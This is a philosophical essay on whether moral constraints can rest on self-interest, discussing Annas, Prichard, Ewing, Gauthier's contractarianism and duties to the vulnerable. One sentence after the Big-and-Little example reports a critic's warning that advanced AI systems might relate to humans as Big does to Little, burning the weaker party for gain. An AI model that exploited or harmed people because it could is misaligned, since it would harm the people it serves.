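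Austen invented Mr Elliot, so he is evidence only that readers find such a man believable. Evidence about real people is hard to collect, because researchers would have to identify undetected wrongdoers before they could study how happy they are. Critics of the ancient view often quote Bernard Williams, who wrote of horrible people who seem to flourish as a healthy animal does, with "the bright eye and the gleaming coat". Annas points out that Williams went on to wonder whether such people really exist, or whether we imagine them, usually in the past. But anyone who denies premise 2 by appealing to misery has to claim that wrongdoers are never content enough for the wrong to have been worth it, not just that they tend to be miserable.

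Mr Elliot's contentment is no evidence against the constitutive claim, since its defenders can say that he has missed honest friendship and love without knowing it. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that lacking virtue is in itself a loss to him, because a murderer may love his wife and have devoted friends.

Hooker proposed a test that isolates virtue by comparing two people whose lives have both been wretched failures, one upright and the other unscrupulous. If virtue benefits those who have it, we should feel sorrier for the unscrupulous one, who has missed a good thing that the other had. Hooker thinks we obviously wouldn't. Annas objects that the answer depends on who is judging, since upright people may well think that the unscrupulous one missed something. This criticism is fair, but if only people who already value virtue can see that it benefits them, the nephew has no way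 of seeing it.

Annas also cites Rosalind Hursthouse, who observes that parents teach their children to be brave and generous for the children's own sake as well as everyone else's. This suggests that most people think virtue is good for whoever has it. But parents also know that decent behavior usually brings rewards, and the philosopher Susan Wolf thought that some of us would have reason to regret it if our children became moral saints.

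### Whether this makes virtue selfish

If the nephew believes Aristotle, and nurses his uncle because he thinks that only a just man can live well, he may still seem to be thinking about himself. Annas replies that a virtue is a disposition to act for the right kind of reason. A man who acted partly for the sake of his own flourishing might do what a just man does, but he would not be just. Similarly, someone who stood up for others only when he would benefit would not be courageous.

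Thomas Hurka argues that defenders of this kind of ethics face a dilemma. If they say that a person's reasons to be generous come ultimately from his own flourishing, anyone who acts on that belief will be self-indulgent. If they tell people not to think about their own flourishing, their theory is self-effacing, as Parfit said egoism could be. Annas denies that aiming at a life of justice and generosity is self-indulgent. She accepts that good people stop thinking about their flourishing, but compares this to mastering a skill. An expert pianist no longer has to think about how to play, as a beginner does, but she can recall those thoughts when she teaches. Similarly, a good person sees that somebody needs help and gives it. If a child asks why this is a good way to live, she can explain without becoming less generous.

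Annas thinks Epicureans do have a problem here, because they aim at their own pleasure and have to hide this aim from themselves to be properly virtuous. But if a good life consists of virtuous activity, aiming at a good life is the same as aiming to be fair and generous. A person aims at her own flourishing rather than someone else's simply because hers is the only life she can live. Critics of modern egoism object that nothing about a person justifies leaving everyone else out of his ultimate aims. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and Altruism*, thinks this objection doesn't apply to the ancient view, on which a person's good consists largely or wholly in acting virtuously.

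This is a good defense against the charge of selfishness, but it is little help to someone who wants to justify morality by self-interest. Annas says that no sensible defender of virtue presents it as a route to a kind of success that good and wicked people would both recognize, because nobody ever thought fairness was a good way to get rich. She offers the virtuous life as the best account of flourishing, and expects people who aren't virtuous to reject it.

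### How much morality asks

Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, argues that what people morally ought to do is hardly ever in their interest. He thinks an act is in a person's interest to the extent that it promotes a life of pursuing and achieving goals the person cares strongly about for their own sake. He accepts the ugly consequence that if the Roman emperor Tiberius cared about nothing more than abusing children and found it more rewarding than anything else, doing so was in his self-interest.

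Morality concerns only the interests of other people, and Finlay thinks it requires us to do as much for them as we can. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, many people gave a few hundred dollars and felt they had done their duty. It would have been morally better to sell their houses and give hundreds of thousands. Finlay argues that if this was the morally best thing they could do, they morally ought to have done it, even if nobody was entitled to blame them for doing less. One of his examples is Zell Kravinsky, an American who gave millions of dollars and one of his kidneys to strangers.

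Perhaps people could train themselves to enjoy a life devoted to other people's needs. A fan of the Chicago Cubs, who are known for losing, might have a more rewarding life if he learned to support the New York Yankees, who often win. Finlay replies that getting rid of our other desires would be painful, and impossible for many of us. It would also be a surprising coincidence if a life devoted to others were the best possible one for the person living it. Other people's needs might even require a person to give up everything at once, leaving no time to enjoy having done so.

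Finlay finds so much conflict between morality and self-interest because he thinks morality is so demanding. Many people would say that selling one's house is admirable but not required. The rule against killing is much less demanding, and most people keep it all their lives with little effort. Finlay therefore doesn't show that constraints often conflict with self-interest. But premise 2 requires only that they sometimes do, and his argument makes it hard to believe that doing right is always best for the person who does it.

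### Thin and thick accounts of a good life

How much the nephew loses by killing his uncle depends on what counts as part of his good. A thin account, such as hedonism or the usual desire theory, describes what makes his life go well without mentioning right and wrong. On a thick account, being just is itself part of his good.

Suppose that he would feel no remorse and that the risk of detection is one in a hundred. With the earlier figures, the murder is worth 89 to him on a thin account. On a thick account, we also subtract the damage to his character. If that damage counts as 50, he still gains 39. If it is as bad as prison, which counted as 1,000, the murder leaves him worse off unless the estate is worth more than about 1,020. To rule out every exception, the damage has to be greater than any possible gain, as it is for Aristotle and the Stoics.

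We still need to explain why murdering his uncle would be such a large loss to the nephew, when swatting a wasp in the sickroom would not ruin his character. The obvious explanation is that his uncle's life matters in a way that a wasp's does not, and that he has no right to take it. On this explanation, the murder is bad for the nephew because it is wrong. Anyone who accepts this can deny premise 2 only by also giving up premise 1, because the nephew now has a reason to spare his uncle that doesn't depend on what he gains. For a similar reason, Finlay avoids defining self-interest simply as having one's good, since people could then count virtue as part of that good and argue that acting morally is always best for us, whatever else we lose.

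One can explain why inner conflict is bad for a person without mentioning right and wrong, so Plato's idea of an orderly soul could solve this problem if murder always produced inner conflict. Whether it does is an open question, and the example of the calm mathematician suggests that it doesn't.

A defender can also reply that virtue may benefit people even if the benefit depends on something else mattering. Ruth's loyalty to Martin enriches her life, although it would be worth little if he didn't matter. This is a fair point, and it means that a decent person who passes up a fortune need not think he was foolish. But Ruth couldn't explain why Martin matters by pointing out how much her loyalty enriches her life.

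## Whether self-interest is the wrong kind of reason to respect others

Suppose the Stoics were right that nothing the nephew could gain by murder would make up for the damage to his character. Premise 2 of the fragility argument, that breaking a constraint sometimes benefits a person more than keeping it, would then be false, and his uncle would be safe. But if asked why he had never touched the medicine, the nephew would say that murder would have ruined his own life. Most people would think this answer leaves out his uncle. Killing a man takes away the rest of that man's life, which seems to be the main reason not to do it.

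The British philosopher A. C. Ewing made this complaint about people who count virtue as part of their own interest. He suggested that someone who judged every action only by its effects on his own character would be "a prig rather than a saint".

### Prichard and the drowning child

Prichard thought that most thoughtful people at some time find their duties a nuisance and wonder whether they really have to do them. In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), he complained that philosophers from Plato to Mill had tried to remove this doubt by showing that doing one's duty makes one happier. If they succeed, he wrote, we will be more willing to act, but "we shall not recover our sense that we ought to do so". Elsewhere he gave the example of someone who doesn't want to get up early. If this person learns that he will gain a good deal by getting up, he may do it, but he won't conclude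 that it is his duty.

Prichard thought that anyone who asks "Why ought I to do what I morally ought to do?" wants a proof nobody can give. *Prichard on Moral Obligation* (2010) explains that, in his view, the only possible answer is "Because you morally ought to." He held that we see that we should repay a kindness as directly as we see that a three-sided figure has three angles. He thought that someone who has come to doubt that he should pay his debts can resolve the doubt only by being in a debtor's position again or imagining it vividly.

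A defender of grounding morality in self-interest may answer that justification and motive can differ. The nephew's own benefit may justify sparing his uncle even if he acts from affection. This doesn't meet Prichard's objection, which is about what makes an act right. Prichard said that a man who pays his bills only because he fears the county court has still done what he ought, though not in the way he ought. Paying is right because he promised the shopkeepers their money, openly or by implication. A kind-hearted debtor who thinks he should pay only because paying benefits him has a nicer motive than the frightened one, but he is wrong about why he should pay.

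This is why, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, it sounds wrong to say that I have a duty to help a drowning child because helping benefits me. The objection is serious for ethical egoism, which is a theory of what makes acts morally required.

Rational egoists can accept this objection because they make no claim about moral duty. Robert Shaver (2022), in *The Decline of Egoism*, points out that Prichard recognized only the moral "ought" and thought any other "ought" described a means to some end. Rational egoists ask what people have reason to do, in a sense Shaver calls "flavorless", and in that sense self-interest clearly matters. If a drowning child's parents offer a reward for a rescue, that gives me a reason to jump in. Prichard often remarked how many philosophers had appealed to self-interest, which would be odd if self-interest were obviously irrelevant to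 what people ought to do.

### Ewing's improvement

Ewing's version of the argument doesn't deny that self-interest gives people reasons. It denies that nothing else does.

Suppose that saving the drowning child would get my sleeve wet and earn me $100. Everyone agrees that I should save her. But according to rational egoism, my only reasons to save her are the $100 and whatever else I would gain, such as her parents' gratitude. The fact that she will otherwise drown is not in itself a reason to save her. Similarly, the fact that I made a promise gives me no reason to keep it unless keeping it benefits me.

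Egoists can't answer this objection by showing that behaving decently always benefits the person who does it. Ewing wrote that even if hurting others never increased my own pleasure, that would not be the main reason hurting them is wrong. His argument still applies if Plato, Epicurus and Hobbes were right about what is in our interest. It is an objection to premise 1, that a person has reason to keep a constraint only because keeping it benefits him.

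Ewing also explained why so many able philosophers had been egoists. One's own happiness is obviously a good reason for doing something, and philosophers like to bring everything under a single principle, so they were tempted to derive all other principles from self-interest.

An egoist can reply that the child's death gives me no reason, but he then has to explain why nearly everyone mistakenly believes that it does. He might say that the belief comes from religion, emotion or evolution, and that people would hold it whether or not it was true. But his opponents can say the same about egoism. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that believing in egoism would have helped our ancestors to reproduce even if egoism were false. The Stanford entry questions this, since people who made sacrifices for their relatives would probably have left more descendants than egoists.

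Shaver suspects that Ewing and his allies are more confident that helping somebody is worth doing for that person's sake than they are in the premises of any such explanation. Their confidence seems reasonable. But as Shaver admits, Ewing's argument gives no reason to an egoist who doesn't share the intuition.

### Guilt and the beaten man

Suppose a bored man who cares about nobody else beats up a sleeping homeless man for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's theory he has made a mistake, because he has broken a rule that people would have agreed to for their mutual benefit. But this is ultimately a failure to look after his own interests, like not saving for retirement. Being the sort of person who breaks such rules leaves him worse off, since others won't cooperate with people like that. The injuries matter only because they explain why the victim would have insisted on a rule against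 beatings.

Southwood's normativity objection applies here. The attacker has reason to be annoyed with himself, as he would be if he had forgotten to renew his insurance, but not to feel guilty. Someone who feels guilty thinks about the man he hurt and may go back to apologize or pay for a dentist, while someone annoyed at his own imprudence has no reason to go back. We also don't blame or punish people for imprudence, though we may shake our heads at a friend who neglects his pension.

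The problem may come from tying morality to bargaining. A company has no feelings, but it can make agreements and punish people who break them. If the only reason to respect others is what we gain from cooperating with them, our reason not to beat up a homeless man is the same kind of reason we have not to break a contract with a company.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism offers several answers, including that Gauthier takes other people's concerns into account. He requires that people not bring to the bargain any gains they made by making others worse off, and the bargain gives weight to what each party wants. This explains why the rules forbid beatings, but it doesn't give the attacker a reason to regret this beating for his victim's sake.

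Another answer is that Kantian theories face the same objection, since they appeal to a person's own rationality as the motive for acting morally. A Kantian who said only that the attacker had been inconsistent would leave out the victim. But Kantians can add that using the victim for amusement is irrational because he is a person. Even if they couldn't, the objection would still count against both theories.

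The entry also mentions Gauthier's "liberal individual", who comes to value the people she cooperates with. She would feel guilty about beating someone, but as with Ruth and her friend Martin, her guilt makes sense to her only if she thinks her victim matters apart from what she gets from him.

A better reply is that the critics are asking for the impossible. If the attacker cared about the homeless man, he wouldn't need Gauthier's theory to see why the beating was a mistake. Gauthier wanted a morality that would also apply to people who care about nobody. Telling such a person that his victim was in pain is no use, because he already knows that and doesn't mind. The only way to give him a reason is to start from something he does care about.

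This is good advice for persuading people. But the rent isn't why the theater is worth saving, so the reply also needs the claim that a person's reasons all depend on what he cares about. Some philosophers accept this. Others think that the homeless man's pain is a reason not to hit him, and that the attacker fails to see it.

Rational egoists can't easily use this reply, because they already believe in reasons that don't depend on what a person wants. They think a man ought to save for old age even if he doesn't care what happens to him then. Shaver makes a similar point about a man who won't get up early. An egoist can say that he ought to, whatever he now wants. If a man's future poverty gives him a reason to act even when he doesn't care about it, it is harder to see why another person's broken jaw couldn't give him one too.

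### Whether favoring oneself is arbitrary

The American philosopher James Rachels compared egoism to racism. In *What Would a Satisfactory Moral Theory Be Like?*, he says racists give less weight to the interests of other races than to those of their own, although no general difference between the races would justify it. He thought egoism made the same mistake by dividing people into the favored and the disfavored. Philosophy Now's *The Best Criticism of Ethical Egoism* prefers this objection to others because it requires egoists to explain what makes them so special, and it doesn't assume an impersonal standpoint, which egoists reject.

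Egoism differs from racism in that it gives everybody the same advice. The egoist doesn't claim that his toothache is worse than yours, only that each of you should see to your own. But racists could also tell everyone to favor their own race, and that would not make their view any less arbitrary.

The Stanford entry on egoism gives two reasons why an egoist can't justify favoring himself merely by saying that he prefers his own welfare, as he might prefer anchovies to broccoli. First, someone who favored blue-eyed people could say that he just likes them, and we would still want to know why their interests should count for more. Second, if a person didn't prefer his own welfare, the egoist couldn't explain why he ought to pursue it.

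Sidgwick offered a better defense. He said the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", so I am concerned with the quality of my own life in a way that I am not concerned with anyone else's. He did not see how anybody could prove that this distinction is not also fundamental to what a person should rationally aim at.

Philosophers disagree about what he meant. He may have meant, for example, that I have my own history and memories and can feel my own toothache. Utilitarians accept all this and still think everyone's toothache counts equally. Some of these facts are also matters of degree. I usually know more about my pain than about yours, but that hardly explains why yours should count for nothing.

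Perhaps Sidgwick was answering Schopenhauer, who argued against egoism that all selves are ultimately one. If so, his remark shows that there are separate people, which egoism requires, but not that their separateness matters in the way egoists think. Or he may have meant that each person's own point of view, like the impartial one, is a natural one from which to judge what to do. But a person also belongs to a family, a country and a species. If it is arbitrary to judge everything by what is good for one's country, the egoist needs to explain why it isn't arbitrary to do the same with what is good for oneself.

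Egoists face a related problem about time. They think I should have a tooth filled today to avoid worse pain next year, since it doesn't matter when pain comes. If they say this is because only the amount of pain matters, it shouldn't matter who suffers it either. Bertrand Russell joked that if a man may care only about his own good, he might as well care only about future Sundays when it is Sunday, and only about Mondays when it is Monday. The egoist can answer that all those days belong to the same man.

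Parfit questioned whether being the same person matters as much as it seems to. Suppose surgeons put half my brain into one body and half into another, and both people wake up with my memories and plans. They can't both be me, since they are two different people, yet it seems reasonable for me to care specially about each of them. Parfit concluded that special concern is justified by psychological connection, not by being the same person. I might then have less reason to care about myself at eighty if I change a great deal by then. Egoists can reply that a continuous chain of memories and plans still links me to my eighty-year-old self. Some people care specially about such a distant self and some don't, so the example doesn't settle whether we have less reason to.

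Sidgwick's distinction does seem to justify giving one's own interests some extra weight. Most people think that parents may do more for their own children than for other people's, and Prichard thought that a man might be right to help his father even if he could do more good elsewhere. If a relationship to a particular person can make such a difference, being that person might too. But a mother who rescues her own child first still thinks that the other child's drowning matters. Sidgwick's point may show that the nephew can reasonably care more about his own life than about his uncle's, but the egoist has to show that the uncle's life by itself gives the nephew no reason.

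In *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, Stuart Rachels (2002) puts the point more brutally by saying that an egoist must deny that a victim's pain in itself gives a torturer any reason to stop. He examines the argument that my pain seems bad to me even before I consider that it is mine, so its badness might give anyone a reason to stop it. Rachels calls egoism wicked, but also very hard to refute.

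### Whether critics of egoism beg the question

An egoist may object that Prichard and Ewing assume what they should prove. They say that we have reasons to help other people whether or not it benefits us, which the egoist denies.

Shaver answers that this depends on what the egoist is trying to do. Prichard was arguing with people who wanted to defend ordinary morality by showing that it is in our interest. Ordinary morality includes beliefs about why we should do things, such as that we should keep a promise because we made it. Anyone defending ordinary morality has no grounds to complain when critics point out that his defense contradicts these beliefs, but an egoist who isn't trying to defend it does.

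In *The Beloved Self*, the British philosopher Alison Hills (2010) takes this more radical egoist seriously. Cummiskey (2012), reviewing the book, explains that she distinguishes an ambitious defense of morality, which starts from premises an egoist would accept, from a modest one, which starts from premises that only believers in morality accept. Hills thinks the ambitious defenses fail because egoists can adapt. She describes a Kantian egoist, who treats his own humanity as an end in itself, and a virtue egoist, who cultivates whatever traits help him flourish. Arguments that work against an egoist who wants only happiness may fail against these two.

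According to Metapsychology's *The Beloved Self*, Hills therefore tries to reassure people who already believe in moral reasons that it is rational to keep believing in them. They can start from the premise that they have reason to help others whether or not it benefits them, as long as they don't infer this premise from the falsity of egoism. The premise may, for example, be self-evident.

But moralists and egoists still have to deal with the fact that intelligent people disagree with them. If two equally careful people get different totals for a restaurant bill, neither should be confident until they have checked. Similarly, it seems that both moralists and egoists should suspend judgment. Hills replies that moralists want more than true beliefs. A good person tries to understand for herself why an act is right, and she can't do this by giving weight to other people's conclusions. Egoists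 don't have this aim and claim only to know what people have reason to do, so they should suspend judgment when equally competent people disagree.

The Stanford entry on egoism replies that if only a Moral Answers Machine could guarantee that I did the right thing, I ought to use it, even though I would understand less. Cummiskey adds that many religious people defer to teachers and scholars about right and wrong. He also asks why a Kantian or virtue egoist should not value understanding as much as a moralist does. His most serious objection is that understanding morality requires understanding why it has authority over us, and Hills herself argues that attempts to establish that authority fail.

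Moralists may not need Hills's argument, because egoists are rare, and Shaver suggests that those who rely on psychological egoism may not be equally competent judges. Hills thinks the agreement among everyone else is superficial, since utilitarians and Kantians explain differently why we should help people in need. Shaver answers that both think the death of a person in need would be bad, and that this is part of the reason to help.

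### Noticing what happens to other people

So far the nephew has known that his uncle's life is at stake, but people often harm others because they don't notice that they are about to. Prichard remarked that we may not see that telling a certain story is wrong until we realize it would hurt someone who is listening. A rule against hurting people doesn't help until we notice that what we are about to do would hurt someone.

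Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, objects that psychological egoism pictures people as always attending to their own satisfaction and not to the world. This picture fits a cold man who goes to the fire because it warms him and takes no interest in the fire for its own sake. Moran thinks it does not fit many of our other pursuits, such as planting a tree or trying to bring down a tyrant. His point is about what motivates people, not about what they have reason to do. But someone who took premise 1 to heart would think he had reason to attend to other people only as the cold man attends to the fire.

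Suppose the nephew rents out a house with a gas heater, and a blocked flue could kill the tenant with carbon monoxide. We are supposing that knowingly causing a death is never in the nephew's interest, so he would never leave the heater running if he knew the flue was blocked. But he has to find out first, and he has a strong reason to check if the tenant's life matters in itself. If only his own good gives him reasons, he has reason to check only as far as an accidental death would be bad for him, which may not be far if the lease makes the tenant responsible for repairs. He may even be better off not knowing, since he would have to pay for the repair once he knew.

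The defender can reply that a sensible egoist would make a habit of checking, because he can't tell in advance which oversights will lead to a lawsuit. Many landlords check their heaters for this reason, and an airline mechanic can be thorough without being fond of the passengers. Prichard admitted that even the best people are blind to many of their obligations because they don't think, so careful egoists may well notice more dangers than absent-minded altruists.

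But the two kinds of landlord would react differently if a neighbor mentioned that a bird had nested in the flue. An absent-minded landlord who valued his tenant's life would be horrified and hurry over, while the nephew would first want to know who was liable.

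## People who can neither help nor harm us

The tenant with the blocked flue pays rent and could take his landlord to court, so even a selfish landlord has some reason to keep him alive. Some people have nothing to offer and no way to retaliate. If moral rules bind us only because everyone gains from having them, it is hard to see why the rules would cover people who give us nothing in return. Kavka conceded that his reconciliation of morality and self-interest did not cover a powerful group's duties to the weak.

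### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume raised this problem in *Of Justice*, part of the same book as the sensible knave. He imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever we wanted. Hume believed that rules about property and promises get their authority from their usefulness, and that such rules would be useless between us and creatures who could not resist us.

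Hume said this is plainly our situation with animals. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think they stood in the same position toward Native Americans, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He also remarked that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery. He thought men acting together were always strong enough to keep this up, but that women's charm usually broke up the men's alliance.

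Hume's own moral theory includes duties to the weak. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, argues that Hume considered a father's duty to look after his children as strict as the duty to repay a debt. Hume also thought the rich had a moral obligation to share with people in need. In his view, these duties come from natural feelings such as sympathy and would exist even if nobody had ever thought of property.

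Someone who thinks that only his own benefit gives him reasons cannot add laws of humanity in this way. He has a reason to be gentle with the creatures if he enjoys it, but he has a reason to hunt them if he prefers that.

Hobbes avoided the problem by assuming that people are roughly equal. In *Leviathan* he argues that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to do without peace. This is a fair description of healthy adults. They are helpless when they sleep, but *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) notes that a theory based on mutual advantage can easily explain why sleepers keep their claims. A sleeper will wake up and be able to help his friends and take revenge on his enemies, but some people will never be able to do either.

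### Big and Little

One of Gauthier's critics imagines two men, Big and Little. Each can make one happy day for himself or give the other two happy days. If they exchange gifts, both have two happy days instead of one. But Big can also get three happy days by burning Little alive. Big cares only about himself, so he burns Little.

The less Little can give Big, the less Big has to gain from burning him for it to be worthwhile. If Little could give Big only 1.1 happy days, Big would burn him for 1.2. If Little could give nothing, Big would burn him for anything better than the one happy day Big could make on his own.

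Little is safer if the two men will keep meeting, because Big can burn him only once and must then make his own happy days, one per round. Suppose burning Little is worth three happy days and Little can give Big *g* happy days in each round. By the same reasoning as for the two households, Big does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is at least (3 − *g*)/2.

| Happy days Little can give | Chance of another round needed to protect him | Average number of meetings |
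|---|---|---|
| **2** | 50 percent | 2 |
| **1.5** | 75 percent | 4 |
| **1.1** | 95 percent | 20 |
| **1 or fewer** | No chance is high enough | None is enough |

The formula does not include what Little loses, so Big's reasons are the same whether Little dies quickly or slowly, and however much Little would have enjoyed the rest of his life.

Even if Big were a constrained maximizer, he would cooperate only if he expected to gain by it, and he does better by burning Little. A Rawlsian might reply that the two men would have agreed to forbid burning if neither had known which of them he was going to be. But Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and Big can ask why he should keep an agreement he would have made only if he had not known how strong he was.

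The same critic suggests that advanced AI systems might one day be to humans what Big is to Little, and warns against assuming they will cooperate with us just because they are intelligent.

### Who would be left out

Gauthier accepted that his theory excludes many whom people ordinarily think they have duties to. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He advised readers whose moral intuitions conflicted with this to trust the theory instead. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, remarks that people's neglect of global poverty and the severely disabled may vindicate Gauthier's honesty. But even if Gauthier correctly described how people behave, it doesn't follow that they are right to behave that way.

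Many disabled people contribute more than most people. The physicist Stephen Hawking could hardly move, but few people of his time did more for their subject. How much someone can contribute also depends on what others provide. A woman in a wheelchair can work in a building with a ramp but not in one with only stairs. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, points out that self-interested people would build the ramp only if they gained more from her work than the ramp cost.

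Contributing something is not enough either. If a disabled man produces goods worth $10,000 a year and needs care that costs $40,000, the people who support him would have $30,000 more each year without him. Defenders of mutual advantage sometimes answer that he benefits others in less obvious ways, such as by creating jobs for carers. Beaudry replies in *Disability and Contractual Expectations* that another industry could create those jobs just as well. Anyone who thinks caring for the man is a better use of people's time than making yoga mats already believes that he matters.

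Even being very useful may not protect someone. A hen is valuable to a farmer, but he can take her eggs without her agreement. The American philosopher Peter Vallentyne explains that Gauthier's theory excludes those who can offer able-bodied adults nothing that the adults could not take from them without consent. To be protected, a person therefore needs to be able to withhold something, and guards in a labor camp may leave their prisoners very little to withhold.

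People who will live three hundred years from now can do nothing to us, even though they may be richer and stronger than we are. Suppose a company can dispose of poisonous waste safely for $5 million, or bury it for almost nothing in drums that will last two centuries. The people who fall ill when the drums leak cannot sue the company or stop buying its products. Its managers may worry about what living customers would think, but that worry gives them as much reason to hide the drums as to dispose of the waste properly.

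The distant poor are a mixed case because many of them make things that richer people buy. Eriksson reports that the political philosopher Robert Goodin observed that the people who cooperate to produce a country's wealth are not the same as the people who live there. A Bangladeshi woman who sews shirts for export helps produce the wealth of the countries that buy them, while a child born in one of those countries with a severe disability may never do so. Mutual advantage would then give richer countries a reason to treat the seamstress fairly, but not to help a farmer whose crops have failed and who has never sold anything abroad.

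### Protection that comes and goes

Hume thought that justice spreads as people become useful to one another. A family needs rules for its own members. When several families form a society, the rules extend to all of them, and when societies start to trade, the rules extend to their trading partners. This is an attractive account of moral progress, but by the same reasoning the rules should stop covering people whom the other side no longer needs.

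In 1621 the colonists at Plymouth, Massachusetts, made a peace pact with Massasoit, the leader of the Wampanoag. About half of the colonists had died during their first winter, and the survivors badly needed food and allies. By 1675 the colonists greatly outnumbered their neighbors, wanted more land, and were at war with Massasoit's son. The causes of the war were complicated. But if the colonists had kept the peace only out of self-interest, their reason for not killing the Wampanoag would have weakened decade by decade, even though killing them was just as wrong as before.

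How much protection a person has also depends on who is threatening him. A skilled swindler has less reason to deal honestly with an old man than a clumsy swindler whom the old man would see through. If the nephew's uncle installed a camera in his bedroom, the nephew would have a new reason not to kill him. Most people would say that the camera made the uncle safer, but it would be strange to say that it gave him a stronger claim to his life, or that he lost this stronger claim whenever the camera stopped working.

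Powerful groups can also make agreements among themselves at other people's expense. The philosopher Charles Mills argued that white people had made such an agreement, sometimes openly, to dominate everyone else, and Carole Pateman made a similar argument about men and women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism replies that these agreements would be irrational, since everyone gains by including people who can give something in return. This is often true, because willing workers usually produce more than frightened ones. But the household that attacked its neighbor every other round did better than it would have in a fair peace. If slavery were wrong only because it was inefficient, a slaveholder could defend it by showing that it was profitable.

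### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier thought that the strong could not take whatever they liked and then start bargaining. His Lockean proviso, which he adapted from John Locke's account of property, forbids people to gain by making others worse off before the bargain. People count as worse off if they do worse than they would have done without the other person, and nobody has to worsen his own position to spare someone else.

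Big clearly breaks the proviso when he burns Little. Big would have had one happy day alone, but he has three because of what he did to Little.

Gauthier still has to explain why Big should obey the proviso. According to Cook, Gauthier's reason is that desperate people who accept an unfair bargain will not keep it willingly, and forcing them to keep it takes resources. This is a good reason not to rob someone whose work you want. It gives Big no reason to spare Little, because Big doesn't want Little to work for him, and after the fire he will not have to force Little to do anything. The proviso governs people who mean to cooperate, and Big has nothing to gain from cooperating with Little.

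Even if the proviso bound everyone, it would not require much. Suppose Big and Little live on an island with just enough fruit for one, and Big is faster and eats it all. He would have eaten it all if he had been alone, so he has not made himself better off at Little's expense, and the proviso permits him to let Little starve. In the same way, it might forbid attacking a severely disabled woman without requiring anyone to feed her.

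### Insurance, trust and affection

The philosopher Lawrence Becker argued that selfish people have good reason to look after the disabled, because anyone may become disabled. They can set up an insurance scheme that provides decent care for everyone who needs it.

Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, ten were born unable to work and another ten will lose the ability later, but nobody knows who they will be. Care for one person costs $100,000. If an insurance scheme covers only people who become disabled later, the 990 who were born able to work pay about $1,000 each. If it also covers the ten who were born disabled, they pay about $2,000 each. Selfish people would choose the cheaper scheme, just as an insurer covers houses against fire but not houses that have already burned down.

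As the Stanford entry points out, people would all agree to the same premium only if they did not know their own condition. Parents could take out insurance before a child was born, and many probably would, but they would do it because they cared about the child.

The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that cooperation in a society depends more on a general climate of trust than on an exact exchange of benefits, and that severely disabled people can contribute to that climate by trusting those who look after them. They also argue that the best evidence of someone's fairness is how he treats people who can neither reward nor punish him.

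This second argument is strong. The jeweler who wanted an honest partner could not know how an applicant would behave when nobody could catch him. If he learned that an applicant had nursed a helpless brother for years with no hope of reward, he would have some of the evidence he needed. An egoist who wants people to trust him therefore has some reason to be kind to the helpless.

But he only has reason to be kind when others will hear about it. Like Pigden's knaves, he can also be honest with his equals and cruel to everyone else, and observers can tell the difference. Slaveholders in the American South bought land and goods on credit from merchants who knew how they treated their slaves. Beaudry similarly distinguishes two meanings of trust. A disabled woman may trust her carer to want what is good for her, whereas merchants need only predict what their customers will do, just as one can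 be confident that a thief will take an unattended purse.

Eriksson doubts that self-interested people would make sacrifices for the trust that disabled people add. Anyone can be trusting, and disabled people, like everyone else, differ in how much goodwill they show.

Andrew Cohen argues that the weak can gain moral standing through the people who love them. Suppose Bob will cooperate with Jane only if she agrees that his dog Rosko has moral standing of its own. If she agrees, she owes it to Rosko, as well as to Bob, not to hurt the dog. Parents could insist on the same terms for a disabled child.

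Most helpless people have somebody who loves them, so this reply covers many cases. But Julia Tanner objects that people may demand protection only for the animals they like, and only when it doesn't conflict with their other interests. That would protect Rosko but not a stray. Eriksson makes a similar objection about disabled people who outlive their parents. She adds that it is unhealthy for anyone's life to depend on making someone else feel loved, because the protector could then abuse them with little fear of losing them. The nephew's uncle has no visitors, so nobody would make the uncle's safety a condition of dealing with the nephew.

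Cohen's reply also assumes that people bring their feelings about others to the bargain. Hatred would then count as well as love. If Bob can refuse to deal with Jane unless she protects his dog, he can refuse to deal with her unless she shuts out a family he despises.

Christopher Morris suggests a broader version, in which decent people refuse to cooperate with anyone who mistreats the weak. Boycotts sometimes work like this. Cook answers that the boycotters have to give up profitable dealings, so they must already care a great deal about the weak. Their concern can give a selfish person a reason to behave well, but self-interest does not explain why they should have it.

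### A game with providers and recipients

Vanderschraaf, who described the invisible Foole, has made the most detailed attempt to include the weak without assuming that anyone cares about them. He argues in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* that self-interested people can share with those who contribute nothing. He developed the argument in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019), and Eriksson describes the game it relies on.

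In each round, the game pairs people at random. One person, the provider, produces something valuable and decides how much of it to share with the other, the recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the goods, but an inactive one can only accept what the provider gives. Most people are providers in some rounds and inactive recipients in others, much as most adults sometimes work and sometimes fall ill. Everyone who is ever a provider does better if providers always give half, even to inactive recipients, than if they give only to active ones.

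A provider might still be tempted to keep everything when his partner is inactive. To deter this, the players treat anyone as guilty who gives an innocent partner less than half. Others then share nothing with him, and active recipients refuse whatever he offers. If everyone follows this rule, nobody gains by breaking it, and it protects even people who are inactive all their lives.

The result is fairly robust. Even a man who has an inactive partner every time he is a provider gains from a rule of sharing with everyone, provided he is inactive himself more than about 29 percent of the time.

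Eriksson accepts that the rule could last but asks why selfish people would choose it. They would do even better by sharing with everyone except the permanently inactive, who are usually easy to recognize. Suppose one partner in twenty is permanently inactive. A provider who shares with everyone then gives up half of what he produces in one round out of twenty, or 2.5 percent of his output, and gets nothing in return for this small loss. By the folk theorem, patient people could equally well sustain a rule that gives nothing to the permanently inactive.

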